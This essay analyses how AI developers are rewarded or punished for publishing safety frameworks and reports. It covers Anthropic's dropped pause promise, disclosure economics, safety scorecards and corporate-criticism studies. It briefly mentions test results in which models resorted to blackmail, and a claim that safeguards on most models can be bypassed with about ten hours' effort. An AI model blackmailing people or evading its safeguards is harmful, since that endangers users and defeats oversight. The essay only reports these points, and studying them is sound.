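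When a rule has a severe consequence, whoever applies it has a reason to find that it does not apply. Anthropic could have weakened that incentive by making the consequence milder or by giving the decision to someone else. It mostly did the former, and required outside review only in rare cases. Candour will still hurt Anthropic, because disclosing high risk in a Risk Report would make headlines, just as the Claude Opus 4 card did.

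Finally, Karnofsky objected to critics who treat any loosening of a safety policy as dishonourable. He thought this made companies "afraid of admitting mistakes" and reluctant to change rules that were not working. He wanted people to judge each revision on its merits, so that companies could change bad policies but would find it hard to change good ones for bad reasons. He said he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy at the start if he had known how people would treat later revisions.

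An earlier revision supports him. In version 2, Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, after finding that the shorter deadline made teams rush out frequent tests instead of improving them. The change may well have produced better evidence about the models, but anyone who counts every loosening as a betrayal would have to condemn it.

Removing the promise to pause is harder to excuse in this way, because other people had planned around it. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the old policy has lost something even if the new policy is better. And the promise would never have put any pressure on the company if critics had agreed beforehand not to object to its removal. Mowshowitz likewise argued that public anger was the enforcement mechanism.

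### Which charges depend on a published promise

Some of the case against Anthropic rests on public documents. In 2023 the company wrote that other developers' recklessness would not excuse its own, and in 2026 it gave other developers' likely behaviour as the reason for dropping its promise. The right to make "course corrections" does not obviously cover this. But Anthropic changed the rule before any model had triggered the higher requirements, so it did not break a rule that was in force. The documents are stronger evidence that Anthropic oversold the promise than that it violated the policy.

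The dates are also awkward for Anthropic. Karnofsky began pushing for the new approach in February 2025, and Thomas recalled that staff could read early discussion of something similar in January. Yet in May, Anthropic published version 2.2 with its assurance that the required safeguards were achievable. Karnofsky now says the goals for the top thresholds "were not close to achievable". This does not prove that anyone lied, because employees can discuss a change for a long time before a company decides on it, and Mowshowitz reported that the board had approved version 3 only recently. But Anthropic could have told readers that some of its staff had serious doubts.

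The claim that employees described the policy as binding depends mainly on private conversations. Habryka's account is specific, and Thomas's admission supports it, since he had no obvious reason to criticise himself and his employer. Karnofsky, who had been at Anthropic for only about a year, thought there was probably some truth in such claims but was surprised by how few details had surfaced about who promised what and who made important decisions as a result. That is a fair objection to the larger claims about how much people relied on these assurances. Staff probably gave them, but nobody has shown how many careers or donations depended on them.

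A company can draw this kind of criticism without publishing anything. Anthropic's supposed promise not to push the frontier never appeared in a formal policy, but people were similarly angry when the company went on to build some of the most capable models available. Ruben Bloom, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that employees had told him in 2022 that the company "commits to not push the frontier", and that the RSP later replaced this commitment as the reason not to worry. A developer with no safety framework would deserve the same criticism if its staff had given similar reassurances.

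Other complaints in the dispute would apply to any leading developer. Critics said Anthropic was racing towards systems it could not reliably test and should campaign harder for regulation. Habryka said people could get around the safeguards on basically any company's models with about ten hours of effort, though other commenters questioned whether this held for biological weapons. One of the harsher critics in the thread acknowledged that none of his objections was unique to Anthropic. Silent developers deserve these complaints at least as much, so it is unfair if Anthropic receives them more often.

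One version of the argument about regulation applies especially to Anthropic. Williams and Freund pointed out that a company that gives up a promise because only collective action can work should, by its own reasoning, push hard for it. They thought Anthropic had not pushed hard enough.

### Judging honesty and judging safety

A broken promise is evidence about whether to believe a developer, but much weaker evidence about whether its models are more dangerous than anyone else's. Suppose company A promises ten safeguards and puts seven in place, while company B promises none and has two. A has broken three promises, but it has five more safeguards than B. The broken promises should matter to someone deciding whether to take a job at A because of its next promise, while someone deciding which company's model is safer to use should consider the safeguards and how well they work. B has broken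 no promises only because it has made none, so its record is no reason to think it would keep them.

The two judgements overlap when the evidence of safety comes from the company itself, which Williams and Freund noted is still largely the case under version 3. A reader who thinks the company oversold its last policy has reason to discount its account of its safeguards and to want outside confirmation of its Risk Reports. But it would be strange to give the benefit of the doubt to a developer that provides no account at all.

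Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking its word but said he expected it to behave much better than its least responsible major rival, because he thought its leaders would choose to. One of his readers found it harder to keep these two judgments apart. The reader no longer took the company's statements at face value, but was "very distressed" that the AI safety community seemed to be punishing Anthropic more than OpenAI, which the reader accused of laughing at the idea of safety. That accusation was unfair to OpenAI, which has its own framework and later paused work on Astra. Still, the reader had noticed that critics can mistakenly let anger about a broken promise decide which company they think is more dangerous.

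## The case that silence costs more than publishing

A company that says nothing about safety may suffer for it, because customers, officials and reporters can treat the silence as a bad sign. Economists have argued since the early 1980s that a sensible audience should do so, and that under certain conditions its suspicion will push nearly every company to disclose. If those conditions held for AI, silence would hurt a developer more than publishing does, and publishers would have much less reason to complain. The conditions hold only partly for AI, so it matters what happens when each one fails.

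### Why silence unravels

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a closed box that could hold zero to a hundred apples. The seller knows the number and can print it on the box, print something vaguer such as "at least three", or print nothing, but he cannot lie. A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have earned more by saying so. A buyer who sees "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed seven. Because the buyer always assumes the worst that the label allows, the seller does best to print the true number.

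Economists call this unravelling. Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students with 3.8 or more reveal their grades, the rest average 2.9, and everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would look better by revealing theirs too. Once they do, the silent students average 2.45, and those above that mark would also benefit from revealing their grades. This continues until only the student with the lowest grade has nothing to gain from disclosure.

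Grossman showed that the argument works even for a monopolist whose customers buy from him only once, because they can work out his motives without any experience of him. Under these assumptions, a law against lying is enough to make the seller reveal the truth, and a duty to disclose would add nothing.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal any of several facts about a product but may not misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable facts, so the salesman tells him everything that matters.

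Both arguments require that disclosures be truthful and free, and that the audience know the seller has something to disclose. Milgrom pointed out that this last assumption is strong, because the buyer in his model can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know."

### An example with three developers

Suppose three AI developers have true safety scores of 80, 50 and 20. The audience knows the three scores but not which developer has which. It credits a silent developer with the average score of all the developers it expects to stay silent. A developer that publishes reveals its true score but loses *c* points to criticism of what it published.

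When *c* is zero, the audience learns all three scores. If nobody published, the audience would credit every developer with the average of 50, so the best developer publishes to get its 80. The other two now average 35, so the middle developer publishes to get its 50. The audience can then infer that the remaining developer, which has published nothing, scored 20.

At *c* = 20 the result depends on what the audience expects. The table shows what each developer gets and, in brackets, what it would get by doing the opposite. An outcome is stable if no developer would gain by switching.

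| Who publishes | Credit for silence | Best (80) | Middle (50) | Worst (20) | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 50 (60) | 50 (30) | 50 (0) | No |
| The best alone | 35 | 60 (35) | 35 (30) | 35 (0) | Yes |
| The top two | 20 | 60 (20) | 30 (20) | 20 (0) | Yes |

The middle developer's conduct is the same in both stable outcomes, and so is the criticism it would face. It loses 20 points in either case if it publishes. If the audience expects every decent developer to publish, it would lose 30 by staying silent, so it publishes. If the audience expects only the best to publish, it would lose 15 by staying silent, so it keeps quiet.

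Companies prefer the quieter outcome, as Smith proves for costly disclosure in general. In the table, when the middle developer falls silent, it gains five points, the worst developer gains fifteen, and the best loses nothing. Developers therefore have no collective interest in moving to the more open outcome, so the audience has to push them there by expecting more of them.

At *c* = 50 no developer publishes, so the audience can no longer tell the best from the worst. Even the best developer would keep only 30 points after criticism, compared with 50 if it stayed silent. This case is a problem for anyone who uses unravelling to dismiss the publishers' complaint, because suspicion of silence can outweigh moderate criticism but not criticism this heavy.

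### When part of the audience ignores silence

So far, we have assumed that everyone in the audience notices who is silent and thinks about why. Now suppose half do not and instead credit any silent developer with 50, the average of all three. The value of silence is then halfway between 50 and whatever the attentive half infers.

At *c* = 20, it is no longer stable for the top two developers to both publish. If they did, the attentive half would credit a silent developer with 20 and the inattentive half would credit it with 50, an average of 35. The middle developer gets only 30 by publishing, so it would stop. When only the best developer publishes, a silent developer gets 42.5. The best developer still gets 60 by publishing and the middle developer does better by staying silent, so this is now the only stable outcome.

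The middle developer stopped publishing because the penalty for silence fell, not because criticism became harsher. With a fully attentive audience that reads silence as 20, it would tolerate up to 30 points of criticism before it stopped publishing, but with a half-attentive audience it tolerates only 15. The inattention has the same effect on its decision as 15 extra points of criticism. At *c* = 20, the middle developer will stop publishing if more than a third of the audience ignores silence.

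Inattention also protects the worst developer directly. Even if publishing were free, that developer could get 35 points instead of 20 by staying silent, because half the audience would still think it was average.

Drawing attention to developers that don't publish safety plans would restore openness without softening criticism of those that do. Softening that criticism might also encourage publication, but it is how readers learn that a framework is vague or that test results don't support a developer's conclusion.

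### Companies that may have nothing to report

A developer may be silent because it has never run the relevant tests. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. One explanation is that outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has any information. A manager who has none usually cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and appear uninformed.

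Using the same scores, suppose that a developer is equally likely to be an 80, a 50 or a 20, and that publishing is free. There is a one-in-four chance that it has run no tests and does not know its score. If it publishes nothing, it has either not tested, in which case its score is 50 on average, or tested and found a 20. Each of these has a probability of 25%, so the audience gives a silent developer a score of 35. A developer that found a 50 will therefore publish, while one that found a 20 gains fifteen points by staying silent. A developer that has not tested loses fifteen points on average, because the audience suspects it of hiding a bad result.

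Only companies with below-average results can gain from hiding in this way, as Smith shows, but more of them can as ignorance becomes more plausible. Conversely, Dye found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to learn whether the firm has information. A competitor's announcement might give investors a clue. Dye and Sridharan (1995), in *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*, recount that after Citibank reported the level of default on its Third World loans, other banks made similar announcements.

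This theory explains one disadvantage of publishing a safety framework, which can arise even if nobody is biased. A framework names the tests a developer intends to run, so readers know that results should exist and become suspicious if none appear. OpenAI faced this suspicion when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. DeepSeek had never said it would test its models for blackmail, so outsiders had no reason to expect a result.

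But ignorance is a poorer excuse for an AI developer than for the managers in Dye's theory, where a firm that knows nothing is no worse than average. A developer that releases a powerful model without checking whether it helps people make weapons has already failed at safety, whatever the test would have found. If the audience rated untested developers at 20 instead of 50, a developer with bad results would gain nothing by appearing untested.

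Penalties for withholding information may not reliably increase disclosure. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models sellers who must pay damages to buyers if an investigator later finds that they hid what they knew. Over a wide range of cases, higher damages lead sellers to disclose less. Because buyers may receive damages, they will pay more for something whose seller has kept quiet, which makes silence more profitable. A fine paid to a government would not compensate buyers, so the result is more a warning about how to design penalties than an argument against having them.

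### Critics who punish half-truths

At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists gave BP a mock greenwash award for advertising its renewable energy investments without mentioning its major efforts in petroleum exploration. Exxon was among the loudest climate change sceptics, yet it attracted less attention from activists. Lyon and Maxwell (2011) used this contrast in *Greenwash* to introduce a theory of how companies respond when critics punish hypocrisy more than silence.

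In one model, a firm has two projects, each of which succeeds or fails environmentally. The firm may or may not learn how a project turned out, and it can withhold what it knows but cannot lie. If it reports one success and says nothing about the other project, an activist investigates. If the activist finds that the firm was hiding a failure, he runs a campaign that costs it money. A firm that reports nothing or reports everything faces no such campaign.

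The threat matters only to a firm that knows of one success and one failure. With no activist, the firm would announce the success and hide the failure. If the expected penalty is greater than anything it could gain by doing this, it has to choose between telling everything and saying nothing. Lyon and Maxwell show that it says nothing when

*r* > 1 / (2 − *θ*),

where *r* is the chance that any given project succeeds and *θ* is the chance that the firm knows how a project turned out. Outsiders know both of these numbers.

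For example, suppose a success is worth 100, a failure is worth nothing, and projects succeed 80% of the time. The firm's true record of one success and one failure is worth 100. If outsiders think there is only a 50% chance that the firm knows any given result, they value it at about 127 when it is silent, because it has a good reputation and may not know its results, so it stays silent. If they think the chance is 90%, they value a silent firm at only about 57, so it discloses both results. A firm whose projects fail more often than they succeed always discloses both, because outsiders expect little of it and proving that it had one success raises its value.

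Campaigns against selective disclosure can therefore make a well-regarded firm with incomplete knowledge of its results "clam up", while getting a poorly regarded firm that measures its results to disclose more. Lyon and Maxwell also found that a firm in their model has no incentive to set up a system for measuring its environmental impact, because outsiders would then be more suspicious of its silence. They took this as a reason for governments to encourage such systems.

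Lyon and Maxwell's theory fits critics who are angrier at an AI developer that exaggerates its safety than at one that never mentions safety. It may even understate the appeal of silence, because full disclosure protects a firm from the activist in their model but did not protect Anthropic from headlines about blackmail. But Anthropic and OpenAI have said publicly that they test their models for severe risks, so it is hard for them to pass off a missing result as ignorance. That should make them less likely to go silent than a developer with a good reputation and no known testing programme.

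### How well AI developers fit the assumptions

The assumption of truthful disclosure fits only some of what developers publish. Grossman had in mind statements that anyone can check after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. He contrasted these with a doctor's claim that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can verify because it does not define "best". A promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk is closer to the doctor's claim, while a model's blackmail rate on a described test is closer to the diamond's weight, at least if outsiders can run the test.

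Grossman thought that a warranty could take the place of a claim too complicated to check. For example, a lawyer doesn't have to explain his whole record if he agrees to a much lower fee when he loses. Buyers would then suspect any seller who offered less than a full warranty. Anthropic's old promise to pause resembled a warranty, since the company would have suffered heavily if its safeguards had fallen short. But Anthropic could rewrite the promise on its own, which a seller cannot do with a contract. A money-back guarantee would also mean little for a catastrophe larger than the company could ever pay for.

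Publishing can hurt a developer, as the backlash to the Claude Opus 4 system card showed, and the harm probably varies more than the example allows. Smith mentions a common criticism of theories like this one, that they assume disclosure costs every firm the same amount. Among AI developers, the most exact and candid are probably hurt the most.

Readers' limited time can also put developers that publish at a disadvantage. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman picks the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he has heard. A developer that publishes a long system card has much less control over which facts readers see, because reporters choose them.

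The audience knows that a developer has something to disclose on some subjects but not on others. A company that has trained a leading AI model must know a good deal about how the model behaves, but it may have no results on a particular danger, such as biological weapons, especially if it has never promised to test for it.

Economic theory is divided on whether outside testing encourages silent developers to disclose more. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when disclosure is costly, better information from elsewhere can leave an audience worse off, because a company has less reason to disclose facts it expects people to learn anyway. But Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, found that public information can also increase voluntary disclosure. Tests of downloadable models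 are valuable for what they reveal, but they may or may not lead the models' developers to publish more.

These theories also don't fully explain why companies volunteer bad news. Smith notes that managers do so more often than the theories predict, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. Anthropic's admission about its missing dataset and OpenAI's six incident reports are hard to explain as attempts to get a higher safety score from that day's readers. If candour earns a developer lasting trust, publishing is worth more than the example suggests.

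Silence hurts a developer only if its audience also cares about safety. A customer who chooses a model solely on price and performance will not penalize a developer for silence, even if they understand what it implies. This may partly explain why Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba can compete without publishing frameworks. Publishing might still have gained them customers, but nobody knows how many.

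Outsiders have more control over their own attention than over any of the other conditions. A business that asks every supplier for the same test results, or a scorecard that gives a failing mark for a missing framework, can increase the disadvantages of silence without increasing criticism of the developers that publish.

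## How safety scorecards grade developers that publish nothing

Few people will look up whether Mistral has a safety framework, but many might notice an F next to its name. A scorecard can only discourage silence in this way if the graders include developers that publish nothing and give them low marks for what they have not published.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index includes developers that publish no safety plan. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, graded only published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded companies that had signed a set of promises to the US government.

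| Scorecard | Who gets a grade | Evidence | Mark for a missing document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | Nine leading developers, whatever they publish | Public documents, news reports, outside tests, a company survey | Reviewers decide, usually F or D- |
| *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Twelve developers with a framework | The framework alone | 0% for a missing item, but no entry for a missing framework |
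| Wang and colleagues | Sixteen companies that signed the commitments | Documents the companies published themselves | 0 for a missing item, but no entry for companies that never signed |

### Grades for nine developers

The summer 2026 Index was the latest edition on the Future of Life Institute's website in early December. The Institute chose the nine companies mainly by how well their models ranked on a public leaderboard, so a developer cannot avoid a grade by saying nothing. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered.

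Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li and Tegan Maharaj are academics who study AI, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng run institutes that work on AI governance, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute converted the grades to numbers, with an A as 4.0, a D- as 0.7 and an F as 0, then averaged them within each of six domains and averaged the domains. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

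| Developer | Overall | Winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
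| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The four developers without a framework took four of the bottom five places. DeepSeek and Mistral failed both because documents were missing and because their models did much worse than most on outside safety benchmarks. Reviewers found Mistral more dismissive of severe risks than any other company in the Index.

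xAI failed even though it has a framework, and finished below Z.ai and Alibaba, which do not. It beat both of them on its framework and on risk assessment, but it got an F for current harms, where they each got a C-. Reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material on a large scale. Alibaba's models, by contrast, did better on the benchmarks than reviewers expected. This domain relies on how models behave and on known incidents, so a silent developer can earn marks in it, and a developer with a framework can lose them.

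### What a missing framework costs

The Future of Life Institute told reviewers that an F in the safety frameworks domain meant "no credible framework". DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. Z.ai and Alibaba received a D- because reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams. The reviewers also had the general pledges that all four companies had signed, though one reviewer dismissed these as generic.

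The frameworks domain makes up only a sixth of the overall score, so the difference between Z.ai's D- without a framework and xAI's D with one is worth about 0.05 points. If Mistral published a framework as good as Google DeepMind's and its other grades stayed the same, its overall score would rise from 0.33 to about 0.66, which is still an F. If Anthropic withdrew its framework and got the same D- as Z.ai in this domain, its overall score would fall from 2.66 to about 2.33, roughly level with OpenAI's.

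These estimates use rounded letter grades and change one domain at a time. A framework would probably help in other domains too, because a company that has named its tests is more likely to run them and report the results. Even so, a developer that publishes nothing can't improve its grade much by releasing one document. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure safety, but it means the Index gives developers little incentive to publish a first framework.

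Reviewers disagreed about how to interpret silence. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had given the Institute policies to examine, and reviewers criticised all three for failing to live up to them. The silent companies could not be criticised for breaking published policies, but they still got the lowest grades, so on balance the panel assumed the worst, as Grossman and Milgrom would advise.

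The three silent developers graded in the winter 2025 edition, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, had still not published a framework by June 2026. This is only weak evidence that bad grades don't push developers to publish, because six months is a short time to write a framework. DeepSeek's grade fell from D to F and Z.ai's from D to D-, while Alibaba's stayed at D-. The lower grades don't necessarily mean that the companies had become less careful, because the Institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military work, and one new reviewer had joined the panel.

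Meta responded as a grader would hope, publishing a fuller framework in April and rising from sixth place to fourth. However, the Institute noted that legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching, which gave Meta a stronger reason to act than a D grade did.

### Developers missing from the table

SaferAI's researchers scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Each score ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how fully the text dealt with the criterion.

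Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework. The study used the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the promise to pause.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave every company low scores on some items. None of the twelve scored above 10% on having a process to discover kinds of risk it had not already listed, or on setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users can get past them. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. Eight had no executive responsible for risk, and seven did not mention internal audits.

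Cohere came last in the table, which omitted DeepSeek because it has no framework. In a footnote, the researchers named eight developers they left out for this reason: DeepSeek, Alibaba and the six that had not kept their Seoul promise. The study gives a company 0% on anything its framework does not mention, so these eight would presumably have scored 0% overall. Including them would have cut the median from 18% to 10.5% and moved Cohere from last place to twelfth out of twenty.

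The researchers had a sensible reason to leave out developers with no published framework. They wanted to show companies how to improve their frameworks, and wrote specific suggestions for each of the 780 scores, so a row of zeros would have added nothing. But someone choosing between Cohere and DeepSeek will find the lowest score on the scorecard for Cohere and no score for DeepSeek. If that reader assumes DeepSeek is about average, Cohere is worse off for having published.

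SaferAI's criteria also reward firm promises over phrases such as "may consider". The researchers accepted that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, but argued that frameworks are supposed to provide this kind of accountability.

Wang and colleagues also graded only sixteen companies, all of which had signed voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The commitments covered matters such as testing models, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated images. The four silent developers and xAI did not sign, so they could not receive a failing grade.

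### Promises kept in private

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, following a method from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They then searched for documents that each company had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point for a question if the documents showed that the answer was yes, and no point if they were inadequate or the researchers found none. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed 76% of the time. They attributed many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments.

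OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Apple 13%, and the average across all the companies graded was 53%. The worst result was for protecting model weights. The paper's summary gives an average of 17% for this, with eleven companies scoring zero, but its detailed results give 23% because Palantir receives full marks there instead of zero.

A company that scores zero may have poor security, or good security that it doesn't describe. The signatories had promised to protect their model weights but not to explain how, and a detailed explanation could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that companies might be complying without saying so, but argued that most could safely disclose more, since each security measure they looked for had been disclosed by at least one company.

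That is a good argument for more disclosure, but it doesn't show that the other companies' weights are unprotected. If the companies described their practices honestly, the true figure is at least 17%. It could be far higher, and nobody outside the companies can tell whether it is.

The same study scored watermarking, the labelling of AI-generated sound and images, much more generously. Companies that did not make such models got full marks because they had nothing to label. This helped to raise the average to 92%, compared with 84% among the eight companies that did make them. A company with nothing to show therefore got zero for security but 100% for watermarking. Either rule is defensible, but a company's total score does not measure the share of its promises that it kept.

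### Good paperwork and safe conduct

A company's overall grade can hold steady or rise after it weakens its promises. Meta's April framework replaced a rule to stop development at the most dangerous threshold with one that allows development to continue with safeguards, and its overall grade rose. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February and kept both its overall C+ and the highest grade for its framework. Both companies also did other things that reviewers liked, and Meta in particular ran more tests.

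Companies can also fail to do what their frameworks describe. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite a commitment to share its evaluation results. SaferAI graded only the text of the frameworks, so this did not count against xAI. The researchers also did not judge whether a company had set sensible thresholds, so a company could score well for defining a threshold so high that a dangerous model would never reach it.

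The choice of evidence can change the ranking. SaferAI put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework had firmer wording. AI Lab Watch, which also considered research and system cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption prevents Meta from detecting child sexual exploitation on its platforms.

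### Who acts on the grades

SaferAI's researchers cite studies suggesting that AI companies often respond to public grades, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Wang and colleagues mention Kogen's 2024 study of an older scorecard, which graded technology companies on users' rights. Kogen interviewed companies and campaigners and found that the scorecard had given campaigners clear, newsworthy material.

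These pressures probably affect silent developers less. A company that hires few people worried about AI safety won't lose many recruits over an F from an American nonprofit. Chinese developers also have more to fear from their own regulators, who can fine them, suspend their services or revoke their licences. The Future of Life Institute suggested that this oversight may partly explain why they make so few voluntary safety commitments.

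Some government purchases have not matched the grades. According to evidence in the Index, Anthropic, the highest-graded company, lost a Pentagon contract in 2026 after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, while the Pentagon took on xAI's Grok, which had a D. France's armed forces ministry signed an agreement with Mistral in January 2026, although Mistral lacked a framework. Defence work provides 10–15% of Mistral's revenue. These governments were buying military tools, and Mistral did not get its F until July, so the deals are weak evidence of how other buyers use grades.

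It is harder to tell whether businesses and investors care about the scores. SaferAI described how they could use its scores, for example to judge the risk of building a product on another company's model, but none of the three scorecards tracked whether they did.

The Index's reviewers are also harder on publishers in their written comments than in their grades. The panel was most troubled that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their promises to pause, and one reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". On military work, reviewers explicitly weighed only Anthropic's record, although their evidence also covered xAI, which offered the military AI "without ideological constraints", and Mistral, whose chief executive said how customers deploy its models was not the company's business. Reports had linked Anthropic's technology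 to a strike on an Iranian school that killed around 120 children, which was a specific reason to single it out. Anthropic still received the highest grade in the domain that covered military work.

Some press coverage reflected the comments more than the grades. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) covered the whole industry. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) appeared the same week and seems to describe the Index. It was about leading companies backing away from some of their safety protocols. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, began with Anthropic and the school before turning to the other companies. None of the three headlines named a developer that had failed, though three articles are too few to represent all the coverage.

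## What studies of other industries found

Companies in other industries have advertised their good deeds for decades, so researchers have far more cases to study than they do in AI. They have counted boycotts, critical articles and news stories about oil spills, and checked whether companies with virtuous reputations drew more of them. Most of this work concerns corporate social responsibility, which covers charity, environmental programmes and other things companies do, or say they do, to benefit society.

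### Boycotts of well-regarded companies

King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, examined whether a good reputation leads activists to overlook a company's failings or makes a boycott more likely. In American data from 1990 to 2005, companies with better reputations were more likely to face a boycott, as were companies that had made more announcements about social responsibility in the previous six months.

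They offered two explanations. A company that presents itself as responsible creates expectations, so misconduct is more noticeable and damages its image more. Activists also want publicity for their cause, and they get more of it by attacking a company that people admire. In an earlier study of 133 boycotts, described by the Kellogg School of Management, King found that boycotts of highly admired companies quickly drew more media attention than boycotts of companies with poor reputations or none.

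Both explanations fit a campaign that the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, began in 1982 against Heinz, whose Star-Kist tuna was caught using methods that killed dolphins. According to *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013), the group's director did not claim that the boycott would noticeably reduce Heinz's revenue. Heinz was an attractive target because a reputation for slaughtering dolphins was "dramatically opposed" to the health-conscious, caring image it wanted.

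If broken expectations explain the boycotts, companies bring some of the extra criticism on themselves. If activists are mainly seeking attention, a company with worse conduct can escape criticism by being obscure. Sharon Gilad, who reviewed the study for the online journal Jotwell in 2013, worried that irresponsible companies would then feel little pressure to improve. But she also raised the less troubling possibility that the announcements were a poor guide to how companies behaved, and that activists recognized this.

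Kotchen and Moon (2011), in *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*, found general support for the idea that companies do good works to offset their bad ones. For example, a company that has polluted a river might announce a conservation programme and then face a boycott over the river. In the data, it would look as if activists had singled out a responsible company, although the pollution caused both the announcement and the boycott. TriplePundit reported that another study, *License to Ill*, found that companies with a history of good works were more likely to behave irresponsibly later, especially if their chief executives cultivated a moral image. This may give activists good reason to watch such companies closely.

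### Everyday criticism

Boycotts are rare, and most activists spend more of their time criticising companies online and in the press. Breitinger and Bonardi (2016), in *Private Politics Daily*, studied 8,054 such criticisms of 451 very large companies between 2006 and 2009, leaving out boycotts and other organised campaigns. They took the data from RepRisk, a Swiss consultancy that tracks threats to companies' reputations.

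Companies that belonged to the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of firms with strong social and environmental records, were about 5% more likely to face criticism in a given year. This result barely met the loosest statistical standard the researchers used, and membership had no significant effect on the chance of severe criticism. Size and fame had larger effects, which the researchers estimated at 14% for higher sales and 17% for owning a top brand.

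The researchers also checked whether each company had disclosed its carbon footprint, which is closer to publishing a safety report than to advertising charity work. Companies that disclosed it were criticised more often, but they also tended to be much bigger. Once the researchers accounted for size, brand, industry and country, disclosure had no significant effect.

That result casts doubt on simpler comparisons. Sustainable Brands' *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Performance Affect Reputational Risk?* describes a study by RepRisk and CSRHub, a ratings company, in which firms that used any of three major reporting systems were more exposed to criticism on average. One of the three was the carbon disclosure project from which Breitinger and Bonardi took their data. Large companies may simply be more likely both to file reports and to attract critics.

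### News coverage of oil spills

Counting criticism does not show whether the companies criticized more had done more to deserve it. Oil spills allow a better comparison because researchers can start from a list of spills and see which ones reached the news. Stäbler and Fischer (2020) argued in *When Does Corporate Social Irresponsibility Become News?*, a study of 1,054 cases in five countries, that the damage a company suffers from misconduct depends largely on whether widely read news outlets report it.

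Luo, Meier and Oberholzer-Gee (2012), in *No News Is Good News*, studied how press coverage of spills varied with companies' environmental records. According to *CSR Offers No 'Halo Effect'*, a magazine summary of the work, the study covered several thousand oil and chemical spills by 20 of the largest oil companies in the United States between 2001 and 2007, and used environmental scores from the ratings firm KLD. Newspapers were far more likely to report a spill if the company had a very good or very bad record than if its record was in the middle.

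The researchers suggested that readers like stories that either surprise them or confirm what they already believe, and that a spill by a middling company does neither. They also used software to count positive and negative language in the articles, and found that the press was no gentler with the greener companies.

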